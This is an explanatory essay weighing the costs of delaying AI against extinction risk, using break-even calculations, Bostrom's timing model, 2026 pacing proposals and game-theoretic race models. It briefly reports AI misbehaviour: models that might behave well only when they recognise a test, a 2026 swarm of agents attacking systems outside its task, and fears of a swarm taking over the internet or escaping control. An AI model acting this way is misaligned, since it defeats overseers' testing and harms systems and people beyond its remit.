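The earlier figures of 100 without AI and 141 with it show how much this matters. Suppose the risk is either 1% or 40%, and both are equally likely. The average is 20.5%, below the break-even risk of 29%, so launching now is better than never launching. Its expected value is 0.795 × 141, or 112. If research could first establish which risk is correct, people would launch if it was 1%, for an expected value of 140, and hold back if it was 40%, for a value of 100. The average is 120, so learning first is better as long as it reduces that value by less than about 6%.

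Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if people learn something by waiting. Delay also does permanent harm, because people who die while waiting can't benefit later. Bostrom adds that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, leaving people unable to change their minds. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to wait for something specific, such as a safety test whose result would change the decision, than to wait indefinitely.

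Not every imaginable danger justifies action, either. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is reluctant to forbid an action on that basis alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss leads to strange conclusions, and so does multiplying it by an enormous benefit such as a 1,400-year life.

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded it was very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their 1946 report, after the first test had gone ahead in July 1945. The fear turned out to be groundless, but only a few people had to spend time checking it, and they largely understood the physics involved.

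AI developers can't yet do an equivalent calculation. Häggström thinks they should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it, and he thinks their current tests can't show this. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might behave well only because it recognises a test. A strict version of his rule could block AI indefinitely, since nobody may ever be able to prove that a superintelligence is safe. But developers who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 40% can't tell whether it is below the break-even risk, however generous their forecast of the benefits.

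## What a delay would cost

Most proposals to slow AI would postpone its benefits rather than cancel them. People would go without those benefits during the delay, and supporters of faster development usually measure this loss in deaths.

### A year's delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean losing about 0.75% of the people now alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required reduction is about 0.08 points.

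The calculation uses Bostrom's daily death toll but is not his. It counts only people alive today and treats all deaths as equally bad. Including future generations would make a delay much easier to justify.

The larger the risk, the easier such a cut is to achieve. A year of safety work has to remove about a thirteenth of the risk if it is 10%, but three-quarters if it is 1%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.4%, and at that level even eliminating the risk would not justify a year's delay to an AI that would end all deaths at once. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, removing a fifth of the 0.4% would be enough to justify the delay.

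### How slow adoption changes the sum

Hospitals will take time to put a new AI model to use, so the number of deaths it prevents will grow gradually. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and the share of deaths it prevents rises steadily over 20 years to a tenth. Delaying frontier AI development by a year could then have three different effects, depending on what happens to adoption.

| Effect of the delay on adoption | Lives lost | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
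|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and regulators use the year to prepare, and adoption still finishes in 2050 | 3.1 million | 0.04 points |
| Every stage comes a year later | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| Every stage comes later, and adoption takes 22 years instead of 20 | 12.4 million | 0.15 points |

A diffusion lag doesn't by itself reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. In the middle row, the total is the same as it would be without a lag, but the losses are spread over 20 years, at about 310,000 lives a year. The total falls only if something other than frontier AI is holding up the benefits and people keep working on that obstacle during the delay. Drug trials and hospital records are likely examples. The total rises if AI would have sped up adoption, because the delay then slows adoption too.

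### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 97% came from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom also asks when to launch. In his simplest model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year before the launch and 0.07% after it. Safety research lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. It is worth waiting as long as the risk is above

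(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. The formula gives these waits:

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
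| 20% | 10% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest waits. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that people might as well launch at once, even at a 50% risk. If they remove 90% each year, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first year or two.

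The advice to launch at a 50% risk depends on valuing every year of the 1,400-year life equally. If people discount future years at 3%, the best choice at that risk is to wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. He uses 2.5% a year because it gives people 40 more years of life on average, but only about 0.75% of people die each year. If the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove 10% of it each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly a decade.

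Slow adoption matters here too, because death rates in the model fall on the day of the launch. If they fell 20 years later and people discounted at 3%, the best wait in the same case would grow from 2.6 years to almost ten. These corrections use Bostrom's equations, but he did not make them.

His practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He assumes that safety progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. In this model, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, developers would test the system and use the results to decide when to launch. He expects such tests to catch clearly terrible systems, but not to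 distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The case for hurrying towards AGI rests on the assumption that researchers can't learn nearly as much from weaker systems. Amodei thinks that was true in 2023, when slowing down to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers can already make some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects after AGI, so there is less reason to rush.

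Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire besides becoming permanent. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but they are reasons to require a larger safety gain from a pause than the break-even figures suggest.

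### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett wants AI to develop faster, and he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he says he would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in that time. At today's death rate, the number would be closer to 620 million.

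His first trade, a year's delay for a ten-point cut in risk, is easy to accept because ten points is 13 times the break-even cut for a year's delay. Whether to accept the second, a decade's delay for a one-point cut, depends on the benefit forecast. If AI would prevent all deaths at once, a decade's delay has to cut the risk by 7.5 points to break even, so one point is far too little. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the break-even cut is 0.75 points and the delay is narrowly worth it.

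Barnett's main argument is that delaying AI wouldn't make it much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and he sees no evidence that the good behaviour of current models is faked. He also gives little weight to effects on the far future, which he thinks nobody can predict.

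The history is sound, but each crash killed a limited number of people and left engineers to study the wreckage. Nobody could learn from an AI failure that caused extinction, though people do learn from smaller failures. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, without hurting anyone. The incident was one of two things that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. Barnett could cite it as a lesson learned through use, with little harm. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, so developers need time to apply the lesson before they build one. A commenter on Barnett's essay similarly argued that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly.

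Barnett also doubts that specialised medical AI would deliver the cures without general AI. He argues that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose agents to do far more for medicine because they could help build everything a treatment requires. This is a good reason to think that frontier AI matters, but also to expect the benefits to arrive slowly, since those industries would take time to build.

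### What people learn by waiting

Economists disagree about the value of delay partly because they make different assumptions about how people discover a technology's dangers. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the dangers simply as time passes. The longer a technology goes without causing a disaster, the more confident people can be that it is safe. Industries may be unable to switch back after adopting it, so the best policy is to adopt gradually and speed up as confidence grows. Faster adoption is better if the possible damage is small or easy to undo. But if the damage would grow along with the technology's productivity, a forecast of faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

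Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use, so they learn nothing by waiting and find problems sooner when adoption is faster. His case is strongest when people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. That condition fits a chatbot that gives bad advice much better than an AI that has escaped human control.

AI developers learn both from use and from the passage of time, and the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company knows more than the regulator about a technology that can't be scaled back, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Good news of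 either kind justifies a higher cap. If the company goes slower than the cap, it preserves the option to stop, so the public is no worse off in expectation. The proof doesn't give a number for the cap, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce one.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much this might reduce the risk. He borrows a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. In his main alternative, a company spends the first year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the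 rest for more safety research. The estimated risk of catastrophe falls to 8%.

The policy would cut the risk by 67 percentage points, from 75% to about 8%, in exchange for a year's delay. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that is unusually worried about AI. But if the original risk were only 5% and all the dangers shrank in proportion, the same policy would lower it to about 0.3%. That cut of 4.7 points would still be six times what is needed to justify a year's delay of an AI that would end all deaths at once.

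These results depend on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the true value is less than 57% of his estimate, no policy can keep the monthly risk under his limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Slowing down without enough safety research can even add risk, because some of the risk builds up with each month that people operate a capable model, and a slower path has more of those months.

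### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary (Nolan, 2026). Building the tools doesn't delay any benefits, so the request makes sense even for someone who expects a great deal from AI and thinks the risk is low.

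Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress now. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

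These waits would delay AI by less than their combined length, because research continues with older models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that waiting 60 to 90 days for every new AI model would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, and waiting 14 days would postpone it by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

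The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A deal between the United States and China makes AI research public and lets companies in many countries advance slowly together.

The table applies the break-even calculation to each delay.

| Proposal | Delay | Break-even cut in risk if AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent a tenth |
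|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 points | 0.02–0.03 points |
| Amodei's extra time for alignment | 1–2 years | 0.75–1.5 points | 0.08–0.15 points |
| Superintelligence in 2040 | 10 years | 7.5 points | 0.75 points |

The short waits give up so little that someone who puts the risk at 10% could support them even with only weak evidence that they help. Häggström (2026) thinks they also achieve very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

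The ten-year delay is harder to justify. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects AI to end all deaths at once has to reject it, because removing the whole risk would gain only 5 percentage points, short of the 7.5 needed. Lifland and colleagues support the delay because they think the risk is far higher and that making it very small will take many years. For people who expect AI to prevent only a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay could be worth it even at a 1% risk, but only if it removed three-quarters of that risk.

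### Slower training, or slower use

The table overstates the loss from waiting until 2040 if AI short of superintelligence can deliver much of the benefit in the meantime. In *AI 2040*, AI keeps improving during the 2030s and the economy grows extremely fast. This is also an optimistic forecast, though it comes from people who favour delay, and it deserves the same scepticism as Amodei's. But people can gain more from AI without a new frontier model. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, wider use of existing models could raise AI's contribution to productivity about tenfold.

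Slowing frontier training is therefore different from slowing the use of existing models. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to improve future models, but a hospital could use the new model straight away. Making hospitals wait years for a proven screening program would lead to deaths now and do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Existing models need some limits because people can use them for cyberattacks, but those limits should depend on the damage each use could do.

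Slower training can leave more computing power for customers. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 45% of its computers to serve customers, 50% to improve its models and 5% for safety research. If it stopped improving its models and used all its computers to serve customers, safety research would advance at half its usual speed. If it instead moved the 50% used for improving models to safety, that research would go 2.2 times as fast and customers would keep their usual service. Moving all its computers to safety would make the research only 2.7 times as fast, because each additional computer helps less. These figures are assumptions, but if returns diminish in this way, a company can get most of the safety benefit of a pause without taking existing AI away from anyone.

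Better medicine, whether from specialised AI or ordinary research, would also lower the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today, so people could be much more patient.

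## Whether being first secures the benefits

A country can want AI's benefits without having a reason to get them before another country does. If a Chinese laboratory found a cure for Alzheimer's, the cure would work just as well on American patients. In early 2021 Israel vaccinated its people against COVID faster than almost any other country, with a vaccine that a German and an American company had developed.

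Other benefits, such as the profits from a new product or a military advantage, go mainly to whoever is first. The gain from winning a race is the difference between a country's position if it comes first and its position if a rival does. Suppose a cure is worth $100 billion to a country's patients whoever discovers it, and the company that discovers it earns $10 billion. If the company is from that country, the country gains $110 billion in total, but only $10 billion of that comes from being first.

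Patients don't always have equal access to a cure, since its owner can charge a high price and a government can keep scarce doses at home. Being first is therefore worth something, but far less than the whole value of the cure. Racing may also make the cure arrive sooner, which is a reason to want fast progress but not a reason to care which country makes it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that countries have no "GDP race", because a race needs a clear finish. In their view, a race to AGI makes sense only if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. Companies can also race for profit. In either case, a forecast that AI will produce cures isn't enough, because anyone arguing for a race has to show that the winner gets a large prize that others don't, or that a rival would do harm with its lead.

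### Racing at an expected loss

Firms may keep racing to build AGI even when they expect that winning would leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

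An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the winner earns 100 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, whoever caused it.

| | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AGI causes a catastrophe | 20% | 40% |
| Expected value to a firm that reaches AGI first | 40 | −20 |
| Expected value to a firm if another gets there first | −40 | −80 |
| Gain from being first | 80 | 60 |

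With ten firms, the winner can expect to lose 20, but a firm that lets someone else win can expect to lose 80, because a catastrophe would hit it anyway. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate".

All ten firms would be better off if none of them built AGI, since each would then lose nothing. But an agreement to stop would be fragile, because a firm that broke it would have no competitors and so could proceed carefully and expect a gain.

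Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that subsidises AI therefore needs to know how many serious competitors there are. The researchers also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too. For the same reason, firms may want rules that bind everyone, so an AI leader can sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

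### Enmity between rivals

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an earlier model in which teams can skip safety precautions to go faster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added a number, enmity, for how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. An enmity of 0 means the team is just as happy for the rival to win, and 1 means it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same idea, suggests that enmity could be low if being first brings little advantage or if a disaster would damage an economy that every firm depends on.

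If the teams know each other's capabilities, the probability that the winner's AI is safe is

leading team's lead in capability ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That gives it slightly less than a 20% chance of a safe victory, worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth half as much. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, overtaking would pay.

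More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. So can better information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its safety precautions to stay ahead.

### Tan's deployment game

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two countries that are both close to deploying AGI. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected values for one country are:

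- if it deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- if its rival does: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Here *π* is the probability that the AI is safe, *V* is the prize, *D* is the damage a catastrophe does to each country, and *I* is the cost of the investment. *D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

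Suppose *π* is 80%, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. A country then prefers to deploy first if the prize is above 12.5, but it expects to gain only if the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, the country expects to lose 130 if it deploys first and 200 if its rival does. If the damage *D* doubles, the country expects to gain only if the prize is above 512.5, but it still prefers to deploy first for any prize above 12.5.

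This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both countries held back, each would get 0 instead of losing 130, and neither would want to deploy alone. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the time before a race starts. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from being first. So the threat of a large enough catastrophe can deter countries from starting a race, even if it can't stop them once each is sure the other will deploy.

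Inspections could help, but mostly early in a race. Tan argues that a country can be more careful if it can verify that its rival is far behind. If it learns instead that the rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system.

### What an inflated forecast does

Exaggerating the winner's prize makes the race worse in all three models. In the example with ten firms, suppose the firms expect a prize of 300 when the real prize is 100. At the same 40% risk, reaching AGI appears worth 100 instead of −20. Being first also seems worth three times as much, so each firm has a reason to move more resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk.

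In Tan's example, the same mistake makes a country expect to gain 30 from a deployment that will lose it 130. Correcting the forecast wouldn't end the race, because even if the country cut its estimate of the prize to 20, it would still rather deploy than let its rival go first. But both countries would see that they were racing towards a loss, which might make them more willing to negotiate.

Exaggerating benefits that everyone shares can have the opposite effect. In the 2016 model, enmity is the winner's extra gain divided by the winner's total gain relative to a disaster. The table uses a lead of 0.2 and made-up values for the benefits.

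| Benefit everyone gets | Extra benefit to the winner | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 150 | 50 | 0.25 | 20% |

Teams that expect AI to bring cures everyone will share have more to lose from a disaster and less reason to mind if a rival wins. A company that believes Amodei's forecast of cures should therefore be less eager to cut safety to win. If it races harder anyway, it probably has a motive other than the cures.

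Tan's model gives a related reason to share the prize. In the same example, neither country would deploy too early if the loser were sure of at least 49% of the prize. Tan suggests guaranteeing that share by treaty, but a loser might not trust a winner powerful enough to ignore the treaty. Benefits that spread without anyone's permission, such as published medical knowledge, don't depend on that trust.

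### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have become economic leaders by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, whether or not they invented them. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) bases this argument on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many engineers who could connect scientists with entrepreneurs, so machinery spread across its industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead as machine tools spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

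Nuclear power fits the same pattern, since France got a larger share of its electricity from reactors than the countries that led the race to build them. Ding thinks the most important condition for spreading a technology is a broad supply of engineers with ordinary skills. He expects the United States to be better than China at spreading AI, and he criticises American policymakers for concentrating on keeping new inventions from reaching China.

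Other scholars raised objections in a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner argues that the theory works only in hindsight, once everyone knows which technologies were general-purpose. The long lag also means that a country's rise may begin decades before politicians can see it. Ding replies that researchers can identify likely general-purpose technologies early by counting how many kinds of patents mention a technology.

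David Kang doubts that Japan is a fair test, because its population was too small for it to overtake the United States. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but Kang could still be right that its population would have kept it from overtaking the United States.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it can spread itself. If AI can reorganise firms without many human engineers, the country that builds the best AI could also be the first to use it widely. Other countries could buy or copy machine tools and computers, but they could not adopt a company's best AI models if the company kept them for its own use.

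In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy institute, Ding said he wasn't offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he concentrates on economic power, which countries can convert into military strength. His cases are good evidence that a country can come second to a technology and still get most of its economic benefits, but they are weaker evidence about a sudden military advantage, because the changes he studies took decades.

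### The dispute over China

Amodei's proposals to slow AI development intensified the argument about China in September 2026. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins". He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, downloadable models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of both. He writes that China is already ahead in downloadable models and that people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

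Those downloads are more a reason to help people use American models, as Ding would recommend, than to train frontier models faster. Leavy's concern is still fair if inspectors could stop American companies from releasing downloadable models at all. But the short waits Amodei proposes wouldn't affect models people can already download.

Amodei also fears a Chinese lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that Chinese projects would risk misalignment and, if they avoided it, could "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei therefore thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. He also warns that if China thought the United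 States was about to win, it might attack Taiwan or American AI projects.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would let a country dominate its rivals. A very advanced AI might defeat one far behind it but not one just behind it. A large lead is also hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres where it runs. The history of the atomic bomb supports their doubts. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb with the help of spies.

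They model the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows what one country gets, first as they think supporters of racing see it and then with their own corrections.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

They lower the 4 to 3 because a winner may not be able to dominate, and the 2 to 1 because racing increases the danger of war, misuse and loss of control. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice. But with their numbers, racing is still never worse than not racing, and it is better if the rival races.

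Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on whether holding back would make the rival more likely to do the same. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, then by their numbers the country should hold back as long as this gives at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. By the supporters' numbers, the chance has to be at least two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so both thresholds are rough. They also don't say what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what.

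They argue that this case is unrealistic because China was not racing to AGI when they wrote in 2025, and that American racing could persuade China to start. They recommend international agreements backed by inspections and penalties for violations, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. They think threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects might also buy time, but could lead to war.

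In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that world leadership was at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that cooperation would be very valuable, but they don't show that China would agree to it or estimate how likely an agreement is.

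### A rival's lead without the benefits

AI that finds weaknesses in software could help an enemy shut down a power grid even if it never discovers a drug. The fear of a Chinese lead rests on forecasts of AI's capabilities, which have recently been too low, so the poor record of forecasts about its benefits does not refute that fear.

In Tan's model, fear of a rival's less safe AI can be reason enough for a country to deploy first. Suppose a country thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, being first reduces the country's expected loss by 100. That is more than the 10 it gives up by deploying, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. But American and Chinese officials can each make this calculation about the other's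 AI, and they can't both be right that theirs is safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

A lead in AI also takes time to become a military advantage. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and reorganised military units. Cyberattacks need much less, because they travel over networks that already exist. The case for keeping up with a rival is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where governments can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

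A dangerous rival is a reason not to fall far behind, but companies can avoid that without going as fast as possible. If American companies are six months ahead, Amodei's rule would let them spend up to six months on safety without losing the lead. Better security would protect that lead. If a company trains models faster but can't stop China from stealing them, it speeds up both countries.
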